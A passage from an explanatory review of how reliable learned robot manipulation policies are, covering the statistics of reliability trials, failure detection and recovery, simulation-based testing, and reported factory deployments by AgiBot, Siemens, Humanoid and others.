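The success rates researchers have proposed differ enormously. Guo and colleagues put the usual industrial requirement at 95 per cent or more, which would allow up to 18 failures an hour on a ten-second cycle. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) proposes a test before installation that requires a policy to succeed in at least 92 per cent of grasps, cause no collisions, drop at most 3 per cent of parts and keep its cycle time within 10 per cent of the existing program's. A robot that only just met the grasp requirement would fail about 29 times an hour on the same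 ten-second cycle. Luo and colleagues name 99.999 per cent as a level for future tests to verify.

How reliable a robot must be depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a robot that has learned an insertion task saves 10 cents per unit compared with manual work, and each failure costs 5 dollars in labour, lost output and scrap. A failure rate of 2 per cent would cancel the saving, while a rate of 0.1 per cent would reduce it by a twentieth. A robot that picks loose parts from a bin can drop one and take another, so its failures cost far less, and a 95 per cent success rate may be enough.

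### How many trials a claim needs

If a policy's true failure rate is $q$, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure is

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn}.$$

This chance falls to 5 per cent when $qn$ is about 3. After $n$ clean trials, engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. The table applies the rule to a ten-second cycle.

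| Success rate to show | Time between stoppages | Clean trials needed | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 17 minutes | 300 | 50 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.8 hours | 3,000 | 8 hours |
| 99.99% | 28 hours | 30,000 | 3.5 days |
| 99.999% | 278 hours | 300,000 | 5 weeks |

If the robot fails once during the test, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and showing 99.9 per cent reliability then takes about 4,700 trials.

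Robotics papers usually report far smaller tests. *Physical AI* gives a lower limit of 83.2 per cent on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, using a slightly stricter convention than the rule above. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose policies, reports that when the success rate is near 90 per cent, the uncertainty is about 19 percentage points either way after ten trials and about 6 points after a hundred.

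Comparing two policies takes even more trials. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 trials of each policy. The same kind of calculation gives about 4,700 trials of each to distinguish 99 per cent from 99.5 per cent. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites an example in which one policy scored 18 points higher than another after 20 trials of each, but there was still more than a one-in-ten chance that the lower-scoring policy was better.

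Engineers can save trials by checking results as they come in, but an ordinary statistical test doesn't allow them to stop as soon as the results look good, because each extra check is another chance for a policy to pass by luck. The sequential tests in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) account for repeated checks and cut the trials needed to compare two policies by up to 70 per cent. Scoring how far each attempt got, instead of only whether it succeeded, distinguished the policies sooner.

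Errors in counting successes matter more as failures become rarer. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) describes a simulated benchmark in which five of 200 scenes registered success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5 per cent. An error of that size hardly affects a comparison between success rates of 40 and 70 per cent, but it would hide every failure of a policy with a 99 per cent success rate if the failed attempts were the ones miscounted.

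Researchers also differ on which attempts to count. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) reports a success rate for a collaborative robot that builds a puzzle cube, leaving out trials that ended because of a power interruption or a disconnected sensor. That is reasonable for judging an algorithm, but a factory would count both as stoppages.

### Why trials are rarely independent

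The rule of $3/n$ assumes that each trial is an independent sample of the conditions the station will meet. *Physical AI* points out that robot trials may share a set-up, an operator or one continuous run. Suppose one batch of sockets in 20 is slightly too narrow, and the policy always fails on that batch but never on the others. Engineers who test 3,000 insertions with a single batch will see no failures 19 times out of 20 and conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. The true rate over all batches is 5 per cent. To show that fewer than 5 per cent of batches are bad, they would need to test 59 randomly chosen batches without a failure, however many insertions they tried with each.

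Milder dependence also weakens a test. Statisticians convert $n$ trials in groups of $m$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how much more alike the results are within a group than between groups. If engineers run 3,000 trials in ten sessions of 300 and $\rho$ is only 0.01, the test is worth about 750 independent trials. The bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.1 to about 0.4 per cent. Spreading the same trials over more days, part batches and grippers makes them worth more.

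### The 13,096-trial connector study

Luo and colleagues ran one of the largest published tests of learned insertion on three connectors from the NIST assembly board: a waterproof connector, a USB plug and a D-sub, the wide multi-pin plug once common on computers. They trained three policies per connector, each with different sensor inputs, and tested every policy from varied starting positions with the socket where it had been during training. They then moved the socket, turned it 45 degrees and retested the policies that used no camera, without further training.

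| Inputs and socket location | Waterproof | USB | D-sub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity, trained location | 931 of 931 | 1,357 of 1,357 | 839 of 839 |
| Position and velocity, new location | 1,035 of 1,035 | 623 of 627 | 960 of 960 |
| Forces added, trained location | 801 of 801 | 791 of 800 | 1,547 of 1,547 |
| Forces added, new location | 662 of 662 | 639 of 649 | 645 of 645 |
| Forces and camera added, trained location | 653 of 653 | 802 of 802 | 788 of 788 |

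The rows add up to 23 failures, all with the USB plug, in 13,096 trials, but the paper's total is 27. Either number gives a success rate that rounds to the reported 99.8 per cent. According to the text, most failures involved USB, so the total may include four failures with other connectors that are missing from the rows.

Failure rates differed widely between connectors, which the overall average does not show. In the per-connector results, the waterproof connector went in 4,082 times without a failure, so its failure rate is below about 0.07 per cent if the trials were independent. The USB plug failed 23 times in 4,235, or 0.54 per cent. At that rate, a station with a ten-second cycle would stop about every half hour. Luo and colleagues attribute the USB failures to the loose metal part in the socket.

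The policies with force sensing but no camera had 19 of the 23 failures. Each combination of connector and inputs had its own policy, so the difference may come from those particular training runs and does not show that force sensing hurts performance. The results describe nine trained policies, and another could perform better or worse.

The comparison with the two vendors measured tolerance for misplaced sockets. It ran ten attempts with the socket exactly where the vendor's program expected it, then shifted the socket in steps of 0.5 mm, with ten attempts at each step, until the program failed repeatedly. The learned policies handled much larger offsets. Luo and colleagues also describe them as more reliable, but ten successes in ten attempts show only that a success rate is above about 74 per cent. The test therefore could not show how a learned policy compares with a tuned spiral search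 when a fixture holds the socket in place, as is usual in a factory.

When a person moved the board by hand during the insertion, the camera policies succeeded in over 95 per cent of 50 attempts, although they had never trained on a moving target. Most failures happened when the person moved the board too abruptly for the controller or well beyond the range used in training.

In a separate experiment, a second arm carried an HDMI socket in random circles at up to 25 mm per second. The policy's only information about the socket's position came from the camera and force sensor. It succeeded in all 1,637 attempts and took 1.09 seconds on average. Two people doing the same task by hand succeeded in all 33 attempts and averaged 1.04 seconds, but 33 attempts are only enough to show that they succeed more than about 91 per cent of the time.

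The key-and-lock policy, which had to find the keyhole by feel, was much less reliable. It succeeded in 92 of 100 attempts with offsets of up to 1 mm, 88 with offsets of up to 3 mm, and 87 with offsets of up to 5 mm. Because both parts were rigid metal, the task required finer force control than plastic connectors did.

### A thousand successes with RL-100

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials on eight tasks, including folding towels and boxes, unscrewing a nut, pouring and loading an orange juicer. The method first trains a policy to imitate about 115 human demonstrations per task. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy, first on stored attempts and later with a short period of further practice on the robot. The average success rate was 67.8 per cent after imitation, 91.8 per cent after training on stored attempts and 100 per cent after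 the final practice. The robots collected about 14 hours of data per task.

The thousand trials combine two versions of the final policy. The slower version generates each action in ten steps and succeeded in all 450 trials across the eight tasks. The faster version generates each action in one step and succeeded in all 550 trials across seven tasks. For safety, Lei and colleagues did not test it on the remaining task, removing the orange, because it handled that task's abrupt change of pose badly.

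If the trials were independent, the pooled result puts the average failure rate below 0.3 per cent for this mixture of tasks and policies. But a factory would install one policy for one task, and most of the individual tests had 50 trials. Fifty trials without a failure support a success rate above 94 per cent, and a policy that fails on average once in 50 attempts would still complete 50 trials without failing 36 per cent of the time. The best-supported claim is for folding towels, where the fast policy succeeded in all 250 trials, which gives a lower limit of 98.8 per cent on its success rate.

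Lei and colleagues also ran the juicing robot in a shopping mall, where it served customers for about seven hours without a failure. If failures come at a constant average rate, this result shows with 95% confidence that the average time between them is longer than about 2.3 hours. That is encouraging for a robot in a public place, but a single factory shift is longer than 2.3 hours.

### Why reliability falls after launch

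*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) gives three reasons why learned policies become less reliable in use: conditions vary without limit, conditions drift from those in the training data, and small errors compound. In a factory, the drift may come from a new lamp, another supplier's plugs or worn gripper pads.

Lei and colleagues tested their policies under changed conditions without retraining, and success averaged 90 per cent over six changes. Altered surfaces did not reduce success in two tasks, but success fell to 80 per cent with distracting objects or a towel of an unfamiliar shape. After one to three hours of extra training on larger changes, the policies succeeded in every attempt to fold a different towel, but in only 60 per cent of attempts to pour into a new container.

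The vision network in Luo and colleagues' connector study also performed poorly when the lighting or background changed. They had trained it to compress and reproduce the entire camera image, so a small plug in a cluttered scene had little influence on what it learned.

Rare conditions can cause most of a robot's failures. Suppose a policy succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time in normal conditions and 90 per cent under low evening sun, which reaches the station for 2 per cent of its running time. The low sun would cause about two thirds of all failures, and an acceptance test on a cloudy morning would miss them.

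### Detecting failures while the robot works

A conventional insertion program checks depth and force, and a learned policy can use the same checks at the end of an attempt. Detecting a failure before it happens is harder. Many policies plan several movements ahead and replan before finishing them. One of Agia's monitors compares successive plans, because contradictions between them suggest that the policy is failing. Such a monitor needs no examples of failure, which are scarce for a good policy.

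In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a failure detector on recorded attempts labelled only as successes or failures. A pretrained video model predicts, in compressed form, what should happen if the robot carries out its planned movements. A second network uses the sequence of predictions to compute a failure score at every step, and the detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

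Zhang and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, which limits false alarms without assuming anything about the score distribution. In its simplest form, engineers record the highest score in each of 99 successful attempts and use the largest of these as the threshold. If the next successful attempt comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues use a threshold that changes during the attempt, with the same kind of guarantee.

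A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is high for a factory. On a ten-second cycle, it produces 3.6 false alarms an hour, as many interruptions as the failures of a policy that succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If the policy fails once in 1,000 attempts and the detector catches 90 per cent of failures, more than 90 per cent of the alarms are false. An alarm therefore should not halt the station by itself, but it could trigger a quick check, such as a light tug on the plug.

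The guarantee also does not limit missed failures, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it holds only while conditions match the calibration data. New lighting can therefore invalidate it just when the policy needs monitoring. On real robots, the detector gave a failed attempt a higher failure score than a successful one 79 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the robot and policy. A detector trained on one policy's attempts did little better than chance on another's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the second policy could recover from mistakes, and that the detector may have taken these recoveries for failures because it had never seen any. Engineers who update a policy may therefore have to retrain its detector.

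### Recovering without a person

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy for the task and another for fixing the scene after a failure. A vision-language model compares recent camera images with the starting scene. When it detects a problem, it names a remedy, such as pushing down a ring that has stuck on its peg, and the recovery policy carries it out. Once the model confirms that work can continue, the task policy tries again. If no remedy works, a person demonstrates one, and the demonstration becomes training data.

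The system was tested on packing a pencil box, stacking rings, and drawing and discarding mahjong tiles, with 20 trials per task. The initial task policy succeeded in 23.8 per cent of trials. Further training on its own successes and on human demonstrations raised this to 77.5 per cent, and adding the recovery policy raised it to 87.5 per cent. The recovery policy added 15 percentage points each for the rings and the pencil box, where one misplaced object blocks everything that follows, and 5 points for each mahjong task. These results show the value of recovery but not of reinforcement learning, because all the training was by imitation.

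Recovery can lengthen the time between stoppages with much less effort than improving the task policy. Suppose a policy fails in 100 of 10,000 attempts, the monitor detects 90 of the failures, and the robot repairs 81 of those. Nine failures then stop the station, compared with 90 without recovery. The ten undetected failures leave the station as defective units in either case, so beyond this point better inspection does more good than better recovery.

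The repair rate will be lower if retries fail for the same reason as the first attempt. Trying again helps when a plug has missed its socket by chance, but a plug with a bent pin will fail every time, and retrying may damage it further.

### Monitoring a station over months

Kim proposes tracking the success rate over the last 100 cycles, with a warning when it falls by 5 per cent and a critical alarm when it falls by 10 per cent. Each task is tracked separately so that a change of product does not look like a decline. If those figures mean percentage points, a policy that starts at 99 per cent triggers a warning after six failures in 100 cycles. If its failure rate tripled to 3 per cent, the station would stop about 11 times an hour, but only about 8 per cent of 100-cycle windows would trigger the warning.

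Longer windows can reveal smaller changes but take longer to show them. Engineers can also check how close together failures occur. If a policy normally fails once in 1,000 cycles, three failures within 300 cycles would happen by chance in fewer than one in 200 such windows. Measurements available from every cycle, such as peak force and insertion time, can reveal wear even sooner because engineers do not have to wait for a failure.

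### Can simulated tests replace real ones?

Simulation would make large numbers of trials affordable. Kim ran 30,000 simulated pick-and-place attempts in under 14 hours on one graphics processor. The first 20,000 covered the whole range of conditions evenly, and the other 10,000 concentrated on conditions where the success rate had been between 30 and 70 per cent. For a gripper with two fingers, the fitted boundary at which half the attempts fail is

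$$\mu^{*}(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m},$$

where $m$ is the part's mass in kilograms and $\mu^{*}$ the friction coefficient. A 0.1 kg part needs a coefficient of 0.43 and a 0.5 kg part needs 0.56. Engineers could use such a map to decide which real parts to test first, but Kim has not yet compared it with a real robot.

In Kim's other experiment, a high score in one simulator did not carry over to another. A vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, trained further on a standard benchmark, succeeded in 97.65 per cent of attempts on that benchmark but in none of 68 attempts in Kim's own test, which uses a different simulator. A conventional program succeeded in all 68, so the tasks were possible. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the simulator, because the objects, scenes and camera views changed too. The program's success also does not rule out a fault in how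 Kim's software passed images and commands to and from the model.

A better test of simulation is to repeat each real trial in the simulator and compare the outcomes. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *RESET* with tabletop tasks such as stacking cups and opening a drawer. They rebuilt each scene in simulation from one real demonstration, and a coding agent practised there and revised a control program. For every real trial, they reconstructed the objects' positions from the first camera image and ran the same program on the same layout in simulation. The real robots ran only the finished programs, so the comparison does not cover learned policies.

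Simulated and real outcomes agreed in 95 per cent of 80 trials on one two-armed robot and in 90 per cent of 80 on another. The first result is only slightly better than always predicting success, which would have agreed 91 per cent of the time because the real robot succeeded in 73 of its 80 trials. The second robot succeeded in 61 of 80, so always predicting success would have agreed only 76 per cent of the time, well below the simulator's 90 per cent.

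Programs controlling a humanoid robot succeeded in 84 per cent of simulated attempts at four tasks but in 13 of 40 real ones. The real attempts showed that the simulation had left out how the robot's balance controller shifted its body whenever its arms moved.

Small errors in the simulated scene can mislead in the same way. When Sun and colleagues deliberately placed the simulated table 2 cm too low, the first program for stacking cups succeeded in 98 per cent of practice attempts, so the agent found nothing to fix. The resulting program succeeded in only 18 to 20 per cent of attempts in the correct scene, compared with 96 per cent when the agent had practised in the correct scene. Replaying the demonstration in the rebuilt scene and comparing the objects' outlines revealed 13 of the 16 geometric errors that broke a skill, but could not reveal wrong values for mass or friction.

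Engineers can also combine the two kinds of test. The approach in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) adds many simulated trials to a few real ones and aims to keep the confidence interval valid. One way to do this is to run $n$ trials both ways, with real outcomes $Y_i$ and simulated outcomes $S_i$, each one for success and zero for failure, and use them to correct the average $\bar{S}$ of a much larger number of simulated trials:

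$$\hat{p} = \bar{S} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - S_i).$$

This helps only if the differences $Y_i - S_i$ vary less than the real outcomes do. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports saving up to a quarter of the real trials when the simulator predicts real outcomes well, and none when simulated and real outcomes are unrelated.

The condition is much harder to meet for a highly reliable policy. The variance of the differences is roughly the share of trials in which simulation and reality disagree, and the variance of the real outcomes is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. At 76 per cent success, the latter is 0.18, so a simulator that disagrees in 10 per cent of trials is useful. At 99.9 per cent success, it is 0.001, so the simulator would have to disagree in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. The lowest disagreement rate in the RESET study was one in 20.

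Engineers can therefore use simulation to reject weak policies and find dangerous conditions, but evidence of 99.9 per cent reliability or more has to come from trials on real parts. Production supplies these trials fastest, since a station running around the clock on a ten-second cycle makes 300,000 attempts in five weeks. The factory can use them as a test only if an inspection catches every faulty unit and somebody is available to clear jams.

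## Learned policies on production lines

Companies call a robot "deployed" after a three-hour trial and after a year of paid work alike. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, drew up a scale that tells such cases apart. (Chen Tang, the first author, is not the Tang who led the IndustReal study.) The scale rates a learned skill by the conditions in which its developers have tested it:

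- level 0: only in simulation;
- level 1: in limited laboratory conditions;
- level 2: in diverse laboratory conditions;
- level 3: in a confined real setting, such as one station in a working factory;
- level 4: in diverse real settings that represent the intended use;
- level 5: in a commercial product.

The ratings are partly subjective because many papers describe only one real-world trial. They also don't account for how hard the task is or how often the robot fails.

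Four-legged walking was among the most mature uses of deep reinforcement learning in robotics. ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics have reported using it in the control software of their four-legged robots, for work such as industrial inspection. Manipulation was generally less mature, with few deployments. Grasping was the manipulation task closest to commercial use, since some firms that pick online orders reportedly use similar learned systems. Learned policies for assembly were not in widespread industrial use.

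Tang and colleagues attribute the lead of four-legged robots partly to cheap, standard hardware and partly to their natural stability, which makes control errors less damaging. Manipulation has succeeded mainly where engineers can list the tasks and objects in advance. Walking robots also have a commercial advantage, because their makers can sell one skill to every customer, while a skill for one connector is worth little to a factory that uses another.

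### AgiBot and Longcheer

The most direct claim to have used reinforcement learning in a factory comes from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, whose chief scientist, Jianlan Luo, led the 2021 connector study and HIL-SERL. In November 2025 the company announced a pilot with Longcheer Technology, a contract manufacturer of tablets and phones. According to The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025), AgiBot claimed that robots learned new skills on the factory floor in tens of minutes, coped with shifts in part position and tolerance, and completed 100 per cent of their tasks over extended operation. A product change required retraining but no custom fixtures.

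The training time is plausible, since laboratory robots have learned single insertions with 15 minutes to a few hours of practice. The completion rate is impossible to judge because AgiBot did not name the task or give the number of attempts, cycle time or hours of human supervision. The company also described the setting variously as an active line, a pilot line and "near-production conditions".

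AgiBot (2026) announced in April that its G2 humanoid robots were working on Longcheer's tablet production lines. Each robot picks up a tablet, places it in a test fixture with millimetre-level accuracy and sorts it after the test. This task tolerates far larger errors than pushing in a connector. AgiBot reported 19 to 20 seconds per operation, up to 310 tablets an hour, about 3,000 per shift, and downtime losses below 4 per cent over more than 140 hours. At 20 seconds per operation, one robot completes 180 operations an hour, so the peak rate implies at least two robots or two arms working in parallel.

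AgiBot's website gives the success rate as over 99 per cent, but the version of its announcement distributed by the newswire AAP gives over 99.9 per cent. At 310 tablets an hour, the first figure would mean at most about three failures an hour, and the second at most about one every three hours. The company credited "simulation-based validation, RL, and on-device intelligence" but did not explain which movements the robots learned by trial and error.

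In June 2026 AgiBot broadcast the Longcheer line live for six days. AgiBot (2026) reported more than 64 hours of operation, 64,828 tasks and a success rate of 99.99 per cent. That rounded rate means four to nine failures, or one every 7 to 16 hours across the whole line. Six failures in independent tasks would support a success rate above 99.98 per cent. The test was about five times as large as Luo and colleagues' 13,096 connector trials, but it covered one line in one week, so the tasks were far from independent.

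It is also unclear whether the success rate is per task or per tablet. The line produced 17,625 tablets, so AgiBot counted between three and four tasks per tablet. Zhang (2026) reports the same 99.99 per cent after more than 17,000 tablets were inspected, in *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, written for the business news service Yicai. A per-tablet rate would mean one or two failures. Output averaged about 275 tablets an hour, a ninth below the peak that AgiBot had announced in April.

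AgiBot did not state how the policies learned or how it counted human help. Zhang reports that early in the broadcast, one robot lost communication with the test equipment, two tablets ended up stacked, and a person had to step in. The robot reported the fault itself, moved to another station and resumed after about two minutes. The reported success rate fell to about 99.96 per cent, so AgiBot evidently counted this incident as a failure. It is unclear whether AgiBot also counted smaller corrections, such as a worker straightening a tablet before the robot reached for it.

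Accounts of the broadcast also differ on the robots' working hours. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes eight robots in "24/7" validation that sorted good tablets from bad with 100 per cent success. But Zhang gives working hours of 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., which fits the 64 hours AgiBot reported over six days.

The robots had run on a secondary line since December 2025 and on the main line since March. In that time a joint team found and fixed about 60 problems, including sensor misreadings that caused collisions, and commands lost because of mismatched communication protocols. Integrators know such faults well, and a better learning algorithm would not have prevented the lost commands. Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, told Yicai that every new application still needs pre-training and post-training by algorithm engineers.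 Li said the unsolved problem is matching the pace of human workers at very high reliability.

AgiBot sounds more optimistic about product changes. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports the company's claims that retraining takes at most four hours per changeover and that 95 per cent of equipment is reused. The four-hour figure is compatible with Li's remark if it applies to a new tablet model at the same station and the engineers' work is for a new kind of job.

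A second customer, the phone glass and components supplier Lens Technology, has since chosen the same kind of work. It and AgiBot plan to put dozens of G2 robots on smartphone test lines, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026).

### A packing station at Siemens

Siemens tested a learned policy in its factory in Erlangen, Germany, and published a frank account of the failures in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026). The policy learned only from demonstrations, so the test shows how well imitation can work in a factory without reinforcement learning. Two robot arms take a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile, push it into the free space in a box that already holds the product, and press down anything that sticks out so that the box closes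 flat.

The engineers started from π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, and worked first in a laboratory copy of the station. They recorded about 900 demonstrations there while looking for a packing method that operators could perform consistently by remote control. People shake the bag to settle its contents, but the model has no memory and struggled to reproduce a repeated motion. The engineers replaced the shaking with a lift that let the contents settle under gravity.

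The engineers then spent about two weeks in the factory, where they recorded another 2,535 demonstrations, or roughly ten hours of data. The first round used a small pile of bags with settled contents, all within the gripper's safe reach. The engineers removed these restrictions in stages, moving on only when the policy succeeded in at least 70 per cent of attempts. Between rounds they recorded recoveries from typical mistakes. They also made special gripper fingertips, added lights, and built fixtures to hold the box and the bin in place, so the station still needed the kind of custom hardware that makes conventional stations expensive.

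The paper does not state the final success rate, which "did not meet expectations", but its breakdown of failures gives an upper limit. In one of the two unrestricted trials, some kinds of failure each made up 7.7 per cent of failed attempts and another made up 23 per cent, which implies at least 13 failures. The same number fits the other trial. Each trial began with 30 bags and allowed one attempt per bag, so the success rate was at most about 57 per cent.

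In 65 per cent of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. The robot picked up several bags at once in 23 per cent, inserted the bag only partly in 15 per cent, and grasped it badly or not at all in 15 per cent. Some attempts involved more than one mistake.

Reinforcement learning might have helped with some of these failures. A reward given only when the box could close would have favored pushing down the last cable, whereas imitation trains a policy only to move as the operator did. Reinforcement learning would do less about the camera views, which the engineers blamed for a large share of the failures. They propose letting a person take over when the policy is about to fail. HIL-SERL also uses this kind of correction, but Siemens intended it as a better source of demonstrations.

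### Humanoid's practice on real robots

*KinetIQ Ascend*, from the robot maker Humanoid, provides the clearest measurement of what reinforcement learning adds to imitation on factory-like work. A vision-language-action model first learned from demonstrations, then practised on two-armed robots around the clock. The practice stage used a form of PPO, with a main reward for completing the task and small penalties for errors such as a missed grasp.

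Humanoid compared the policy it was training with a frozen copy of the starting policy, which controlled about a tenth of the attempts throughout training. The comparison matters because changing conditions at a real station can also affect the reward. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the frozen policy's reward rose just as much, so training had not improved the policy.

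| Task | Robot time | Success before and after | Output per hour before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move steel bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor | about 5 days | 60% and 67% of grasps | 291 and 412 rings |
| Pick a bottle from a box and hand it to a person | about 3 days | 80% and 98% of attempts | 85% increase |
| Lift a storage box with both arms | about 4 days | 77.6% and 98.9% of attempts | 122 and 279 boxes |

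The gain on the bearing rings came almost entirely from speed. The average cycle fell from 27.2 to 19.5 seconds, while the number of rings moved per cycle stayed at about 2.2. Engineers played back the model's planned movements faster, first at 1.25 times the original rate and then at 1.5 times. After each increase, the arm began to lift before the gripper had closed, and practice then restored the success rate. The original policy performed very poorly when engineers ran it directly at the highest speed.

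The policy practised only the picking stage of the ring task, but the whole cycle became faster. Similarly, practice with water bottles alone raised output by 40 per cent for snack cans and 13 per cent for soft bags. If this holds in factories, engineers would not have to retrain the robot for every variant of a part.

The policies still fail too often for an unattended station. At 12.8 seconds per attempt, a failure rate of 1.1 per cent means about three failed lifts an hour. Humanoid's target of 99.9 per cent success would mean one every three and a half hours. The company expects to reach it with more training, because the real training curve has so far followed a simulated one that went on to reach 100 per cent. This extrapolates from the part of the curve where progress is fastest, and the last failures may come from conditions that the simulation lacks, such as worn fingers. Humanoid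 ran all the tests itself, before deploying the policies for customers.

### Paid work and other factory trials

Some robots that use Physical Intelligence's models already earn money, though in warehouses and a laundromat rather than on production lines. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two partners, Ultra and Weave. Ultra's robots pack online orders in customers' warehouses across the United States. One worked a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when it failed. If the figure is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Weave's robots fold laundry in San Francisco. Adding Weave's own recordings to the model's initial training halved human interventions per load.

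Both partners adapted the models by supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation learning. Physical Intelligence published its Recap method for learning by trial and error three months before these accounts, and its RL-token method a month after them. In October 2026 it opened a test version of a service that lets other companies fine-tune its models on their own data. Ultra and Weave show that learned policies can do paid work with human backup, but they provide no evidence about reinforcement learning.

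Simplexity Robotics has applied learned policies to a traditional factory job, loading metal parts into lathes. Le Fil Robotique's *Simplexity Robotics entraîne un seul robot à servir deux tours CNC* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a report by the outlet Pandaily, describes one robot serving two lathes. The robot places each part in a clamp with about 0.5 mm of clearance and removes it after machining. Its policy learned from 600 recorded real-world trajectories. During operation, the policy proposes several possible movement sequences, and a separately trained evaluator scores them.

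The evaluator acts like a critic, improving the choice of action without changing the original policy. Force measurements also go to the policy and to an impedance controller, which helps the robot recover when a part sticks. Simplexity claimed 100 per cent success at the insertion but did not give the number of attempts. It showed the demonstration at five times normal speed, so the cycle time is unknown. Simplexity has reportedly delivered 100 robots to production lines, but the lathe result comes from a conference presentation, not from a customer's factory.

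Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, has credited both a vision-language-action model and reinforcement learning for the company's humanoid robots, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026). TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) reports that two of the robots completed about 90 per cent of their tasks in a three-hour trial at Xiaomi's car plant. Four months later, TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reported a 98 per cent success rate in loading self-tapping nuts, one percentage point below human workers, which means the robots failed twice as often. The success rate on two newer tasks was 90 per cent.

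Customers sometimes report results themselves, which is a better check than a supplier's statement. BMW reported that Figure 02, a humanoid robot, moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours at its plant in South Carolina (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). That is about 72 parts an hour. BMW also added safety barriers and improved the plant's 5G coverage for the robot. The battery maker CATL has had robots from Galaxy General (Galbot) since they passed acceptance testing in March 2026 (Gasgoo, *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars*, 2026). Neither article explains how the robots learned their tasks.

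### Where the cases fall on the scale

The table applies the six levels to the cases that have some information about how the policy was trained. The scale was meant for reinforcement learning, but its definitions of test conditions work equally well for imitation learning.

| Case | How the policy learned | Source of the results | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot at Longcheer, 2025 | reinforcement learning on the robot | AgiBot | 3 at most |
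| Tablet testing at Longcheer, 2026 | reinforcement learning in an unknown role | AgiBot, with outside reporting | 3 |
| Nut loading at Xiaomi | reinforcement learning in an unknown role | Xiaomi | 3 |
| Bag packing at Siemens | imitation | Siemens engineers | 3 |
| Order packing by Ultra | imitation | Ultra | 5 |
| Rings, bottles and boxes at Humanoid | imitation, then reinforcement learning on the robot | Humanoid | 2 |
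| Lathe loading by Simplexity | demonstrations and a separate evaluator | Simplexity | 1 or 2 |

The most advanced deployment relied on imitation, and the best-documented use of reinforcement learning has not left its developer's site. AgiBot already sells the G2, so its tablet robots would count as level 5 if the company showed that reinforcement learning trained the skill it sells. Results within level 3 also vary widely. Siemens' policy failed in at least two attempts out of five, while the tablet robots reportedly failed in about one task out of 10,000.

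There are at least two possible explanations for why reinforcement learning is rare at the higher levels. The method may still be too demanding, because it needs safe practice, resets and a reliable success test for each task. Or companies may first use imitation to get a working policy and then improve it by trial and error, so reinforcement learning would reach customers later even if it worked well. The companies Humanoid and Physical Intelligence both follow that order. Wider use of reinforcement learning in policies that customers already run would favour the second explanation.

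### When learning is cheaper than programming

For a factory, the alternative to a learned policy is a conventional program, a custom machine or a person. Suppose a new product costs $F_c$ to set up by conventional programming and $F_l$ to set up by learning, and the factory will make $n$ units. Let $d$ be the extra running cost per unit with the learned policy. If learning is cheaper to set up but more expensive to run, it costs less in total when

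$$n < \frac{F_c - F_l}{d}, \qquad d = (t_l - t_c)\,v + (q_l - q_c)\,k .$$

Here $t_l$ and $t_c$ are the two cycle times, $v$ is the value of a second of station time, $q_l$ and $q_c$ are the failure rates, and $k$ is the cost of a failure.

In a hypothetical example, setting up a conventional program costs $20,000 and setting up a learned policy costs $4,000. The learned policy takes 12 seconds per cycle instead of 10 and fails in 0.5 per cent of cycles instead of 0.1 per cent. If each second costs one cent and each failure costs $5, the learned policy costs 4 cents more per unit and is cheaper in total for runs of up to 400,000 units. If it failed in 2 per cent of cycles, that limit would fall to about 139,000 units. If it were as fast and reliable as the conventional program, it would be cheaper at any volume.

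None of the companies above has published set-up and running costs for both a learned policy and a conventional system doing the same job, and the 2021 connector study gave no costs. Humanoid compared its robot's gains with imitation learning, so they do not show whether the robot beats a conventional ring feeder.

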